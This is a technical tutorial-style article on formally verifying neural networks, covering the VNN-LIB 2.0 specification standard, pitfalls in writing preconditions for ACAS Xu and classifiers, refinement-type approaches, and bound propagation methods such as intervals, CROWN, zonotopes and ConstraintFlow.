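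Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had no formal definition of its grammar or meaning, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers of verifiers had implemented incompatible variants. Version 1.0 also allowed only one network, with one input array and one output array. To compare two runs of a network, users first had to merge two copies of it into a single file. The verifier couldn't identify the copies as the same network, so it couldn't reuse a bound from one copy in the other.

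*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the new version on 14 December 2025. Version 2.0 has a formal grammar and semantics. A query can declare several networks and mark one as equal to another, which makes global robustness straightforward to state. Queries can also refer to values in hidden layers. The type checker requires both sides of a comparison to have the same number format, and it rejects indices outside an array's declared size.

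VNN-LIB 2.0 also addresses a mismatch over rounding. Many verifiers treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, although the deployed network uses floats. Specification authors can now write `float32` to request a result about the float computation, or `real` to let the verifier ignore rounding, accepting that the result may not hold for the deployed network.

Each verifier's developers have to add support for VNN-LIB 2.0. Roy and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that the teams behind several leading verifiers had committed to doing so, and that the annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, would use VNN-LIB 2.0 benchmarks that year. A verifier that conforms to the standard has a `supports` command, which lists the features the verifier can handle. The *VNN-LIB Solver Database* runs this command on each registered verifier and publishes the results, so users can search for one that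 handles, for example, multiplication between variables.

### Physical units and normalised inputs

People state requirements in feet and seconds, but networks usually train better on inputs of similar size. The ACAS Xu networks therefore receive normalised inputs, which the system calculates by shifting and rescaling the measurements. The numbers in CAISAR's tutorial imply that the system subtracts about 19,791 from the distance in feet and divides the result by 60,261. The precondition of Property 1 then looks like this:

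| | Physical units | Network input |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 55,947.691 to 60,760 | 0.6 to about 0.680 |
| Direction of intruder | −π to π | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Heading of intruder | −π to π | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Own speed | 1,145 to 1,200 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| Intruder's speed | 0 to 60 | −0.5 to −0.45 |

The output is also normalised, so the limit of 1,500 on the COC score becomes about 3.991. Someone who converted the inputs but forgot the output would check against a limit about 376 times too high. The network would almost certainly pass, and the error would not show in the verifier's result.

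Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about meaningful quantities with proofs about a network's raw numbers. In Vehicle, the author writes the property in physical units and includes the normalisation as a function in the specification. For the car, that function maps sensor readings from −4 to 4 metres onto 0 to 1. The limits of ±3.25 metres become 0.09375 and 0.90625, and the compiler produces two queries, one for each way of breaking the output range. If x0 and x1 are the normalised readings and y0 is the output, the query for outputs that are too low contains the condition

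16·x0 − 8·x1 + y0 ≤ 2.75

This is the same as v + 2s − p ≤ −1.25, but would be hard to recognise as a statement about a car on a road. Alternatively, one can add the normalisation to the network as extra affine steps, so that the network itself accepts feet and seconds.

### Input sets that are too large, too small or empty

Suppose a network has a categorical input that can be No or Yes, encoded as 0 and 1. The exact precondition is "x = 0 or x = 1", but each "or" can make verification much slower, particularly for categories with many values. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the common shortcut of writing 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 instead, which includes meaningless inputs such as 0.97. A bound proved for the whole interval also holds at 0 and 1. But if verification finds a counterexample at 0.97, the bound may still hold for every input that can occur.

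The designers of ACAS Xu avoided encoding the previous advisory as a number by training separate networks. The previous advisory has five possible values, and they reduced the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation to nine values between 0 and 100 seconds. Each of the 45 combinations has its own network.

An input set can also be smaller than its description suggests. Property 3 is meant to cover an intruder that is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. Its precondition requires ψ ≥ 3.10, which allows the intruder's heading to deviate from head-on by up to about 2.4 degrees, but only to one side. Because angles run from −π to π, a small deviation to the other side gives a ψ just above −π, such as −3.12, which is outside the set. A proof of Property 3 therefore does not cover nearly half of the encounters that most readers would expect it to. Property 6 handles both sides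 by giving θ two intervals joined by "or".

In the worst case, the input set is empty. If someone swapped the limits for N's first input, writing X[0] ≥ 1 and X[0] ≤ −1, no input would satisfy both. Roy and colleagues define a query as unsatisfiable when no input makes all its assertions true, so this query is unsatisfiable for every network. The verifier would report that both N and M meet the bound, although M returns 4 at (1, 1). Mixed units can also empty the input set, for example if own speed must be at least 1,145 (in feet per second) and at most 0.5 (normalised).

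The statement "for every x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))" is logically true when no x satisfies P, just as a function whose input type is empty can have any output type. A simple precaution is to run the query once without the output assertion. The verifier should then report "satisfiable" and give an example input, which a person can check against the intended situation.

Sometimes the input set is right but the postcondition is too strict. Property 2 has the same precondition as Property 1 and requires that COC never has the highest score, which is the worst. Katz and colleagues found that the property fails on 35 networks, but later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat the previous advisory.

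### Scores without a natural scale

A range is most useful for an output with a unit, such as a steering angle in degrees. An image classifier produces a unitless score for each label, and a final function called softmax usually converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score does not change the result. Two networks can therefore have identical softmax outputs even though only one meets a requirement that the "pedestrian" score lie between 0 and 5.

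Every network that ends in softmax produces values between 0 and 1, whatever its training, so we learn nothing about a particular network by proving that its outputs lie in that range. The specification for a classifier usually has to state an ordering instead, for example that "pedestrian" scores higher than every other label.

### Input sets that nobody can define

It is harder to specify when a classifier should score "pedestrian" highest. The natural precondition is "the image shows a pedestrian", but a verifier needs a formula over pixel values. Intervals work for ACAS Xu because each input is a measurement that is meaningful by itself, so "far away" can become "at least 55,947.691 feet". The brightness of a single pixel doesn't indicate whether an image shows a pedestrian. Pedestrians can wear black or white and stand anywhere in the picture, so almost any pixel can have almost any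 brightness. Pixel intervals wide enough to include every image of a pedestrian would therefore also include nearly every image of an empty road.

This matters only when the required output depends on what the image shows. If a network calculates a steering angle from a camera image, the angle should stay within the mechanical limits for every possible image, so the precondition can allow every pixel its full range. That input set is easy to write down, though enormous.

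The data manifold is the set of inputs that a network will meet in use. It is usually a tiny part of the space of possible inputs, and Cordeiro and colleagues note that in most cases it has no precise mathematical definition. The most common substitute is a small region around each image in the training set. People have already labelled these images, so the requirement is that if x is a valid image and every pixel of x is within ε of the corresponding pixel in a labelled image, that image's label must have the highest score for x.

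The data set may contain thousands to hundreds of millions of images, too many to write into a specification. CAISAR and Vehicle can instead read them from a separate file. In one CAISAR example, the robustness goal for a whole file of handwritten digits takes five lines, not counting the definition of robustness.

Someone still has to choose ε, and too large a value can make the requirement impossible to meet. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.5, the region around every image includes the plain grey image with every pixel at 0.5. No network can give that image two different labels, so no network can meet the requirement for a data set with at least two labels. In general, the regions around two images overlap if the images differ by at most 2ε at every pixel.

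With a small ε, the regions cover very little. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel can change pixel values along sharp edges by much more than ε, so the shifted photograph usually falls outside the region even though it shows the same pedestrian.

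## Checking a range layer by layer with intervals

A type checker can check a neural network's output range in two ways. A programmer can write the whole network in a language with refinement types and leave the proof to the language's SMT solver, but so far this has worked only for very small networks. Alternatively, each layer can have its own typing rule, which computes a range for each output from the ranges of the layer's inputs. Applying these rules takes only about twice as much arithmetic as running the network, but the resulting ranges are often too wide. For network N, the rules give a maximum of 4, so they can't prove the declared limit of 2.5, even though the true maximum is 2.

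### Types that check only the shape

Refinement types can also describe properties of a neural network other than its output range. *Refty*, by Gao, Li and colleagues, uses them to catch mistakes in a model's construction before anyone spends computing time on training it. One example is an image classifier written in PyTorch, a popular library for building networks. If the images are 28 by 28 pixels, the first layer produces 16 arrays of 26 by 26 numbers, and the next layer averages these down to 13 by 13. The layer after that must accept 13 × 13 × 16 = 2,704 numbers. The programmer has to calculate this figure by hand, and the program crashes if it is wrong.

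Refty collects such constraints from every operation in the model and uses an SMT solver to find settings that would violate them. In Gao and colleagues' tests, which included well-known image models such as AlexNet, it found every error and raised no false alarms. They cite a study of programs that use TensorFlow, another such library, in which incompatible array shapes caused 24 of 175 bugs.

Refty's types cover array dimensions, number formats and settings such as filter size, but not the values of the weights. Both N and a copy of N with its output weights multiplied by 1,000 would pass these checks, even though the copy's output can reach 2,000.

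### Giving the whole network to the type checker

The type checker needs the weights to check the output itself. In *Neural Network Verification for the Masses (of AI graduates)*, Komendantskaya, Stewart and colleagues (2019) tried this in F* with a single neuron. The neuron was meant to act as an AND gate, which returns 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. They trained it in Python and copied the result into F*. It multiplies its two inputs by 0.194 and 0.195, adds the products, and returns 1 if the sum is at least 0.184.

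They then asserted that the neuron returns 1 whenever both inputs are within 0.3 of 1. F* translated the neuron and the assertion into a formula, and the SMT solver Z3 proved it without help. The same paper describes two less convenient alternatives. In the Python version, Z3 only generated test inputs, and a person had to prove by hand that the tests covered the whole region. In Coq, they could not get a direct proof even for the single input (1, 1).

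The assertion is true, but with these weights the neuron computes OR instead of AND. On the input (1, 0), the weighted sum is 0.194, which is above 0.184, so the neuron returns 1 where an AND gate should return 0. The assertion covers only inputs near (1, 1), where AND and OR agree, so proving it could not reveal the mistake.

Kokke, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2020), in *Neural networks, secure by construction*, developed the approach into two libraries, StarChild for F* and Lazuli for Liquid Haskell, a version of the language Haskell with refinement types. The documentation of *StarChild* also uses an AND gate, this time with assertions for all four combinations of inputs. The network is a single neuron with a sigmoid activation function:

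σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

The sigmoid rises from near 0 for very negative z to near 1 for large z. Both weights are 228300/13 and the bias is −337910/13. The assertions require the network to return exactly 1 when both inputs are within 0.24 of 1, and exactly 0 when both are within 0.24 of 0 or when one is within 0.24 of 0 and the other is within 0.24 of 1.

Lazuli states similar requirements with range types. In Ecosyste.ms' *Lazuli*, a copy of the library's documentation, the type Truthy contains the numbers from 0.9 to 1.1 and Falsy those from −0.1 to 0.1. One of the tests has the type

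Falsy → Truthy → TRUE

where TRUE is a refinement of the Boolean type that contains only the value True. The body of the test runs the network and compares its output with 0. Liquid Haskell accepts the test only if it can prove that the comparison succeeds for every pair of inputs in those ranges.

### The AND gate's sigmoid

StarChild's assertions cannot be true of a real sigmoid. Suppose the input that stands for "false" is 0.24 and the one that stands for "true" is 1.24, the largest values that the assertion allows. Before the activation function, the neuron computes

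z = (228300 · (0.24 + 1.24) − 337910)/13 = (337884 − 337910)/13 = −2

The sigmoid of −2 is about 0.12, but the assertion requires exactly 0. *The Sigmoid Function and the Universal Approximation Theorem* gives a machine-checked proof that the sigmoid is always positive, so no input could satisfy the assertion. Rounding can turn an extremely small number into 0, but not 0.12.

The proof must therefore be about a simpler function that StarChild uses in place of the sigmoid. This function is probably the line z/4 + 1/2, cut off at 0 and 1, which has the same value and slope as the sigmoid at z = 0 and reaches 0 at z = −2. That would also explain the choice of 0.24, because with any larger margin z could exceed −2 and the output could exceed 0.

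Further evidence comes from *Amethyst*, a related Agda library whose "sigmoid" must also be a simplified function. Its AND gate has two weights of 50 and a bias of −75. In the documentation, the network returns exactly 0 on (0, 1), although the sigmoid of 50 − 75 = −25 is about 1.4 × 10^−11, which a float can easily represent.

The solver is probably the reason for the substitution. According to Komendantskaya, Kokke and Kienitz (2020), in *Continuous Verification of Machine Learning*, Z3 supports addition and multiplication of real numbers but not the exponential in the sigmoid. The only solver they knew of that supports exponentials, MetiTarski, is unlikely to find a proof with more than four or five variables. They suggest replacing activation functions with piecewise linear ones, made of straight segments, and cite the work on StarChild and Lazuli.

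They also argue that the simplified network can replace the original if it is accurate enough, so that the proof covers the network in use. But if the deployed network keeps its sigmoid, the exact assertion is false. With one "false" and one "true" input, the sigmoid version can return up to about 0.12, so its output needs a range type such as {v : 0 ≤ v ≤ 0.12}.

### Why larger networks defeat this approach

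StarChild comes with two example networks for Fashion MNIST, a standard dataset of small clothing images. According to its documentation, F* "chokes up" on the larger one. One network's file name indicates 100 inputs, 64 ReLU neurons and 10 outputs, for a total of 7,114 weights and biases, so the larger network has at least that many.

Komendantskaya, Kokke and Kienitz describe a basic classifier for handwritten digits with 784 inputs, 128 hidden ReLU neurons and 10 outputs. It has 101,770 weights and biases. The formula for each output contains all 128 hidden neurons, and the formula for each hidden neuron contains all 784 inputs, so every input appears at least 1,280 times in the solver's query. Each ReLU also adds a choice between two cases. Komendantskaya and colleagues expected a query of this size to overwhelm any SMT solver, and Kokke and colleagues concluded from their experiments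 that SMT solvers do not scale to the sizes required.

Those results date from 2020, and the StarChild repository has been read-only since September 2023. A 2025 talk on Vehicle at the Topos Institute still described proofs about whole networks as infeasible in an interactive theorem prover such as Coq, and recommended specialised verifiers instead.

### One typing rule per layer

A type checker can avoid the large formula by handling one layer at a time. Let x be the list of values entering a layer, and let l and u be the lists of their lower and upper limits. Split the layer's weight matrix W into two parts. W⁺ keeps the positive weights and has 0 everywhere else, while W⁻ keeps the negative weights and has 0 everywhere else. The rule for the affine step is

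if l ≤ x ≤ u, then W⁺l + W⁻u + b ≤ Wx + b ≤ W⁺u + W⁻l + b

The inequalities apply to each element of the lists separately. The product of a weight and its input is largest at the largest input if the weight is positive, and at the smallest input if the weight is negative. The upper bound therefore multiplies W⁺ by u and W⁻ by l, and the lower bound multiplies W⁺ by l and W⁻ by u.

For example, if a lies between 0 and 3 and b lies between 1 and 2, then 2a − 5b is at most 2 · 3 − 5 · 1 = 1 and at least 2 · 0 − 5 · 2 = −10.

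The rule for ReLU applies the function to both limits:

if l ≤ z ≤ u, then ReLU(l) ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ ReLU(u)

This rule works for any activation function that never decreases, including the sigmoid. For StarChild's AND gate, the affine rule gives an upper limit of −2 when one input is "false" and the other is "true". Applying the sigmoid to that limit gives about 0.12, so the rules prove the correct range without an SMT solver or a simplified sigmoid.

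Two general rules connect the layers to each other and to the declared type. Composition allows the checker to chain layers together:

if f : A → B and g : B → C, then g(f(x)) has type C for every x of type A

Subtyping allows it to compare the final result with the declaration:

if f : A → B, and every value in A′ is in A, and every value in B is in B′, then f : A′ → B′

Checking subtyping for general refinements requires a proof that one condition implies another, but for non-empty intervals it requires just two comparisons per value. The range from l to u fits inside the range from l′ to u′ if l′ ≤ l and u ≤ u′.

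To infer a network's output type, the checker starts with the declared input ranges and applies the affine and ReLU rules to each layer in turn, computing an interval for every neuron. This is the same calculation as interval bound propagation, although verification researchers would call each interval a bound where programming language researchers would call it a type. Albarghouthi places interval bound propagation among the methods that execute a network on an infinite set of inputs instead of a single input.

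The calculation uses each weight once for the lower limit and once for the upper limit. The digit classifier with 101,770 weights and biases therefore needs about 203,000 multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in well under a second.

### Why the rules are sound

The rules never give a range that excludes a possible output. The proof, by induction over the layers, shows that the claim holds at the input and that each layer preserves it.

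For any input that satisfies the declared limits, the input values lie within their ranges by assumption. Suppose the values x entering some layer also lie within the ranges the checker has computed for them, so l ≤ x ≤ u. For each neuron, the layer first adds a bias to a sum of products w · x_k, where x_k is the kth value in x and w is its weight. If w is positive, then w · x_k ≤ w · u_k. If w is negative, multiplying by it reverses the inequality l_k ≤ x_k, so w · x_k ≤ w · l_k. Adding these inequalities and the bias gives the upper limit in the affine rule. The same argument with the inequalities reversed gives the lower limit.

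The layer then applies ReLU. Since ReLU is a non-decreasing function, the ReLU of a number between two limits lies between the ReLUs of those limits. The layer's outputs, which are the next layer's inputs, therefore lie within their computed ranges. Repeating this argument through the last layer shows that the network's output lies within its computed range.

This proof assumes exact arithmetic. A program that computes the limits with floats has to round lower limits down and upper limits up, because otherwise a rounding error could leave a possible value outside its range. It also has to widen the ranges to allow for rounding errors in the network's own calculations.

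### Network N under the interval rules

Both of N's inputs lie between −1 and 1. The affine rule gives x1 + x2 a lower limit of −1 − 1 = −2 and an upper limit of 1 + 1 = 2. The difference x1 − x2 is largest when x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, which gives 1 − (−1) = 2, and smallest when x1 = −1 and x2 = 1, which gives −1 − 1 = −2. ReLU then replaces both lower limits with 0, and the output layer adds the two results.

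| Quantity | Range from the rules | True range |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | −2 to 2 | −2 to 2 |
| x1 − x2 | −2 to 2 | −2 to 2 |
| ReLU(x1 + x2) | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| ReLU(x1 − x2) | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| y | 0 to 4 | 0 to 2 |

The declared output range is 0 to 2.5. The lower limit passes, since 0 ≤ 0, but the upper limit fails because 4 is greater than 2.5, so the checker can't accept N's type, although the type is correct.

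The checker also can't conclude that the type is wrong, because the rules are sound but not complete. A network can satisfy the bound and still fail the check, as N does. For M, the variant of N that does violate the bound, the rules give a range of 0 to 6, so M fails too. The verdict has to be "unknown" for both networks.

Interval checking can still prove weaker claims about N. If the inputs lie between −0.625 and 0.625, the computed upper limit is 4 × 0.625 = 2.5, and the check succeeds. It would also succeed on the full input set if the declared limit were 4.

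### What the intervals leave out

Every range in the table except the last is exact. The error arises when the output layer adds the two hidden values. The first, ReLU(x1 + x2), reaches 2 only at the input (1, 1), and the second, ReLU(x1 − x2), reaches 2 only at (1, −1). An output of 4 would therefore require x2 to be both 1 and −1. The intervals for the hidden values don't record that both depend on the same x1 and x2, so the affine rule has to allow for every combination of their values.

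The intervals for the hidden values h1 and h2 allow every point in a square with sides from 0 to 2. The pairs that N can produce satisfy h1 + h2 ≤ 2, so they fill only the triangle below the square's diagonal. No input produces the pairs in the other half, including the corner (2, 2), which gives the false maximum of 4. Dross and Kanig's weighted average lost precision for the same reason.

Interval bounds can be too wide even where the ReLUs have no effect. Near the input (0.5, 0), the robustness requirement from earlier allows each input to change by up to 0.1. Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 stay positive there, so the ReLUs change nothing and N computes (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, which ranges from 0.8 to 1.2. The interval rules bound x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 separately, each as 0.3 to 0.7, so the x2 terms don't cancel and the output bound is 0.6 to 1.4, twice the true width.

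The result also depends on how the function is written. For the equivalent formula for N from earlier, x1 + max(|x1|, |x2|), interval arithmetic gives −1 to 1 for the first term and 0 to 1 for the second, so the output range is −1 to 2. The upper limit is correct, but the lower limit is too low. Since both calculations are sound, the output must lie in both 0 to 4 and −1 to 2, and therefore between 0 and 2. This happens to be N's exact range and proves the declared type, but large trained networks have no such second formula.

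Depth can make the problem much worse. Suppose a network applies N's hidden weights ten times in a row, with biases large enough to keep every ReLU's input positive. The first two layers turn (x1, x2) into (2·x1, 2·x2), apart from a constant, because

(x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1

(x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2

Each further pair of layers doubles the values, so after ten layers they have grown by a factor of 32. The interval rules double the width at every layer, which gives a factor of 1,024. The computed range is therefore 32 times too wide, even though each layer's rule gives the tightest possible limits for the intervals it receives.

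Tighter bounds on single neurons would therefore not help. The checker has to keep some relation between neurons as it moves through the network. For N, the relation h1 + h2 ≤ 2 would be enough, because the output is h1 + h2. It is a valid refinement type for the pair (h1, h2), but no pair of range types can express it. The checker can keep such relations by bounding each neuron with linear expressions in x1 and x2 instead of two fixed numbers, so that terms such as x2 and −x2 can still cancel.

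## Tighter bounds from linear relaxations

A linear relaxation bounds each ReLU with one straight line above its graph and one below. Each neuron's upper and lower bounds are then linear expressions in the neurons before it, and a verifier can substitute these expressions into one another until only the network's inputs remain. For network N, this reduces the computed maximum from 4 to 3, which is still too high to prove the declared limit of 2.5.

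### Two lines around a ReLU

Suppose the verifier has already bounded a ReLU's input z between l and u. If l is at least 0, the ReLU returns z, and if u is at most 0, it returns 0. A single line describes it exactly in both cases. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is unstable. Its graph then has a corner at z = 0, so the verifier needs two lines.

The best upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). It rises by u over a distance of u − l, which gives

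ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

ReLU is convex, so between l and u its graph never rises above the line joining its points at l and u. Any line that is lower than this one somewhere in the interval is also below the graph at l or u, so it is not an upper bound.

The lower line is αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. It never exceeds the ReLU, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. The line matches the ReLU for negative z if α = 0, and for positive z if α = 1.

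### The bound of 3 on N

Both hidden neurons of N have inputs between −2 and 2, so the upper line for each is 2(z + 2)/4 = z/2 + 1. Substituting it into the output gives

y ≤ ((x1 + x2)/2 + 1) + ((x1 − x2)/2 + 1) = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

The bound improves because x2 cancels, which happens only if the verifier substitutes back to the inputs. If it stopped one step earlier and used the intervals for x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, it would get (2 + 2)/2 + 2 = 4 again.

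For the faulty variant M, the same method gives an upper bound of 5. The interval rules give 6, and the true maximum is 4.

On smaller input sets, the method proves N's type where intervals fail. If both inputs lie between −r and r, the computed maximum is 3r, so the check succeeds for r up to about 0.83, while intervals succeed only up to 0.625. When no neuron is unstable, the lines are exact, so the result is exact too. Near the input (0.5, 0), backward substitution gives the true range of 0.8 to 1.2. It also removes the 32-fold error from the ten-layer example.

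The intermediate result y ≤ x1 + 2 contains more information than the final number. Combined with the lower limit of 0 from the interval rules, it gives N the type

(x1, x2) → {v : 0 ≤ v ≤ x1 + 2}

This is a dependent refinement, so wherever a program can guarantee x1 ≤ 0.5, the type implies that N's output is at most 2.5, without further analysis of the network. A linear relaxation calculates the coefficients of such a refinement, whereas liquid types choose the refinement from a list of candidates. The inferred type is correct but not tight, since N's output never exceeds x1 + 1.

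### Backward substitution

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, turned this calculation into a method for deep networks, CROWN. A closely related method, DeepPoly, followed in 2019. To find an upper bound for a neuron, the verifier takes these steps:

1. Write the neuron's input as a linear expression in the outputs of the previous layer.
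2. Replace each of those outputs with its upper line if its coefficient is positive, and with its lower line if its coefficient is negative.
3. Replace each z with its own affine formula, collect the terms, and repeat from step 2 until only network inputs remain.
4. Insert the largest value of each input with a positive coefficient and the smallest value of each input with a negative one.

A lower bound uses the opposite choices. The verifier needs a neuron's l and u before it can draw that neuron's lines, so it runs the whole procedure for each layer, starting with the first.

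*Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) works through an example with the same two hidden neurons as N. Here x1 lies between 0 and 0.6 and x2 between 0.1 and 0.7. The network's two outputs are h1 + h2 + 0.5 and 2·h1 − h2 − 1, where h1 and h2 are the hidden values, and the first output must always be larger. Interval rules give ranges of 0.6 to 2.3 and −1.3 to 1.6, which overlap. Backward substitution lowers the first output's maximum to 2.05, but the ranges still overlap. Applying backward substitution to the first output minus the second gives a minimum of 0.2, which proves that the first is always larger.

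Much of the benefit in this example comes from bounding the difference between the two outputs as a single formula, 1.5 − h1 + 2·h2. Since h1 is at most 1.3 and h2 is at least 0, plain intervals also give a minimum of 0.2.

### Choosing the lower line

The choice of α did not affect N's upper bound, because both hidden values have positive coefficients and the calculation used only upper lines. It does affect the lower bound. With the same α for both neurons,

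y ≥ α(x1 + x2) + α(x1 − x2) = 2α·x1 ≥ −2α

The best choice is α = 0, which gives the true minimum of 0. CROWN's standard rule sets α = 1 if u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise, to minimise the area between the line and the ReLU. For N, u and |l| are both 2, so the rule sets α = 1 and the bound is −2, which is looser than the 0 that interval rules gave. Both bounds are sound, so the verifier can keep the tighter one.

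Sometimes neither α = 0 nor α = 1 gives the best bound. For example, the expression ReLU(z) − z/2 could occur in a network with a shortcut around the ReLU. It equals |z|/2, so its minimum for z between −2 and 2 is 0. Replacing ReLU(z) with the lower line αz gives (α − 1/2)z, whose minimum is −1 for both α = 0 and α = 1. With α = 1/2, the z terms cancel and the bound is exactly 0.

Singh and colleagues describe α-CROWN, which automatically searches for good α values for all the unstable neurons. It treats the final bound as a function of these values and improves them together by gradient descent, the method also used to train networks. Any α values between 0 and 1 give a sound bound, so the search can stop at any time.

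A search guided by the final bound is useful because tighter lines around individual neurons can sometimes produce looser bounds on the output, as *Fastened CROWN* (2019) reports.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of α on a classifier of handwritten digits with four layers of 1,024 neurons. They looked for the largest change to every pixel for which they could still prove that the network would not switch to a randomly chosen wrong label. This change averaged 0.00823 with Fast-Lin, an earlier method that makes the two lines parallel by setting α = u/(u − l). CROWN's rule raised the average by 21%, to 0.00997, but took 3.6 seconds per image instead of 1.5.

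No choice of α can bring N's upper bound below 3. A tighter bound requires a different method, such as splitting the neurons into cases.

### Zonotopes and the cost of each method

Zonotope analysis works forwards through the network and keeps the relation between neurons. A zonotope represents each value as a centre plus multiples of shared noise symbols, which are unknown numbers between −1 and 1. In N, the inputs are the noise symbols ε1 and ε2, so the hidden neurons receive ε1 + ε2 and ε1 − ε2.

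At an unstable ReLU, the usual rule encloses the graph between two parallel lines with slope u/(u − l). For N these are z/2 and z/2 + 1. The rule places the value halfway between them and adds a new noise symbol to cover the remaining distance:

h1 = (ε1 + ε2)/2 + 1/2 + ε3/2

h2 = (ε1 − ε2)/2 + 1/2 + ε4/2

y = h1 + h2 = 1 + ε1 + ε3/2 + ε4/2

The ε2 terms cancel, and the output lies between 1 − 2 = −1 and 1 + 2 = 3. The upper bound is the same as for backward substitution, but the lower bound is looser because the parallel lines fix α at 1/2.

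Star sets generalise zonotopes by adding linear constraints on the noise symbols. This lets them keep both lower lines, 0 and z, as well as the upper line, but extracting the limits requires a linear programming solver. The table compares the methods on N and gives the approximate work for layer k when every layer has n neurons.

| Method | Range for N | Work for layer k |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 to 4 | 2n² multiplications |
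| Zonotope with r noise symbols | −1 to 3 | proportional to r·n² |
| Backward substitution, α = 1 | −2 to 3 | proportional to k·n³ |
| Backward substitution, α = 0 | 0 to 3 | proportional to k·n³ |
| Star set | 0 to 3 | up to two linear programs per neuron |

Each unstable neuron adds a noise symbol, so zonotopes require more computation in later layers. The running time of backward substitution is proportional to m²n³ for a network of m layers with n neurons each. Zhang and colleagues report that CROWN took about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons. Optimising α takes longer because each adjustment requires another pass through the network.

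### Sigmoids and other curves

Backward substitution works with any activation function that can be bounded by a line above and a line below. For a curve, the lines are usually a chord, which joins two points on the graph, and a tangent, which touches it at one point.

The sigmoid bends downwards for positive z. On the interval from 0 to 2, the chord between its end points therefore lies below it, and any tangent lies above it. The end points are σ(0) = 0.5 and σ(2) ≈ 0.881, so the chord has a slope of about 0.190. The tangent at z = 1 has a slope of about 0.197. After rounding the lower line down and the upper line up, the result is

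0.5 + 0.19z ≤ σ(z) ≤ 0.535 + 0.197z

The lines are never more than about 0.05 apart. Interval rules would allow any value from 0.5 to 0.881, whatever the value of z.

For negative z, the sigmoid bends upwards, so the chord is the upper bound and a tangent is the lower bound. If the interval includes both negative and positive values, CROWN draws the upper line from the left end of the curve to touch it at a point on the positive side. The equation for that point has no simple solution, so CROWN finds it by binary search. On the interval from −2 to 2, the line touches the curve at about z = 0.92. The lower line starts at the right end and touches the curve on the negative side.

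Zhang and colleagues found that such curves added only about 20% to the running time compared with ReLU.

### Products and attention

An affine layer multiplies uncertain values by known weights. Some networks also multiply two uncertain values together. The most important example is attention, the operation that language models use to combine information from different words. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, give its standard definition:

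Attn(Q, K, V, M) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M)V

The network computes queries Q, keys K and values V, all lists of numbers, from the words. Multiplying queries by keys gives scores, which softmax turns into positive weights that add up to 1. These weights then multiply the values. The constant d is the length of each query, and M can exclude some words. Attention therefore multiplies uncertain quantities twice, with a softmax in between.

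Products have linear bounds too. If a and b both lie between −1 and 1, then a + 1, b + 1 and 1 − a are never negative, so neither are their products. Expanding (a + 1)(b + 1) ≥ 0 and (1 − a)(b + 1) ≥ 0 gives

−a − b − 1 ≤ ab ≤ b − a + 1

At a = b = 0 the true product is 0, but these bounds allow anything from −1 to 1. In general, each bound is off at the centre by the product of the two ranges' widths, divided by 4.

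As a result, errors multiply. If earlier layers make every range entering an affine layer twice as wide, the widths of its output ranges also double. But if two ranges centred on zero both double in width, the range of their product becomes four times as wide, and the product of two such results becomes 16 times as wide.

Softmax can amplify the error further. With only two words, the first word's weight is the sigmoid of the difference between the two scores, so the chord and tangent bounds apply. If each score lies between −1 and 1, the weight lies between about 0.12 and 0.88. If the query and key ranges double, the scores lie between −4 and 4 and the weight between about 0.0003 and 0.9997, which excludes almost none of the values the weight could take.

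In the final multiplication, interval rules also ignore the fact that the attention weights add up to 1. Suppose both values lie between 2 and 3, and both weights lie between 0.12 and 0.88. Attention returns a weighted average of the values, so the output must also lie between 2 and 3, but interval rules give a range of about 0.48 to 5.28. Writing the second weight as 1 minus the first narrows the range to about 1.12 to 3.88, which is still far too wide.

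Verifiers for attention therefore use special rules. Singh and colleagues describe multi-norm zonotopes, which have rules for softmax and for products of lists. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) cites work by Wei, Wu and colleagues that derives convex bounds for softmax.

### Checking the rules themselves

A mistake in any of these rules could make a verifier report a false bound as proved. In *ConstraintFlow*, Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2024) note that users often report subtle bugs in the standard libraries, which implement the rules in thousands of lines of code. Their ConstraintFlow language expresses the DeepPoly method in 13 lines and can check the method's soundness automatically.

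A ConstraintFlow program begins by declaring what the verifier will store for each neuron. For DeepPoly, this is two numbers, l and u, and two linear expressions, L and U, with the condition that the neuron's value v satisfies

l ≤ v ≤ u and L ≤ v ≤ U

This is effectively a refinement type for every neuron, and a dependent one, since L and U mention other neurons. Each rule must preserve it: if the inputs to an operation satisfy their conditions, the output must satisfy its own. ConstraintFlow translates this requirement into formulas for an SMT solver. For the upper line of an unstable ReLU, the solver has to prove that

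l ≤ z ≤ u and l < 0 < u implies ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for all real numbers l, u and z. Since l and u are variables, a single proof covers every ReLU, whatever the network's weights. The price is that the formula multiplies variables together, so it falls outside the linear arithmetic that refinement type checkers usually require. The check covers arbitrary network architectures up to a size limit, and takes a few minutes.

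#### Rules written by language models

*Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (Gu, Singh and Singh, 2025) uses large language models to invent the rules. A model generates a rule in ConstraintFlow's language, and a separate program checks the syntax and prompts another model to repair any errors. The SMT solver then either proves the rule sound or returns a counterexample. If the rule fails, the program scores how badly it fails and includes the score and the counterexample in the next prompt.

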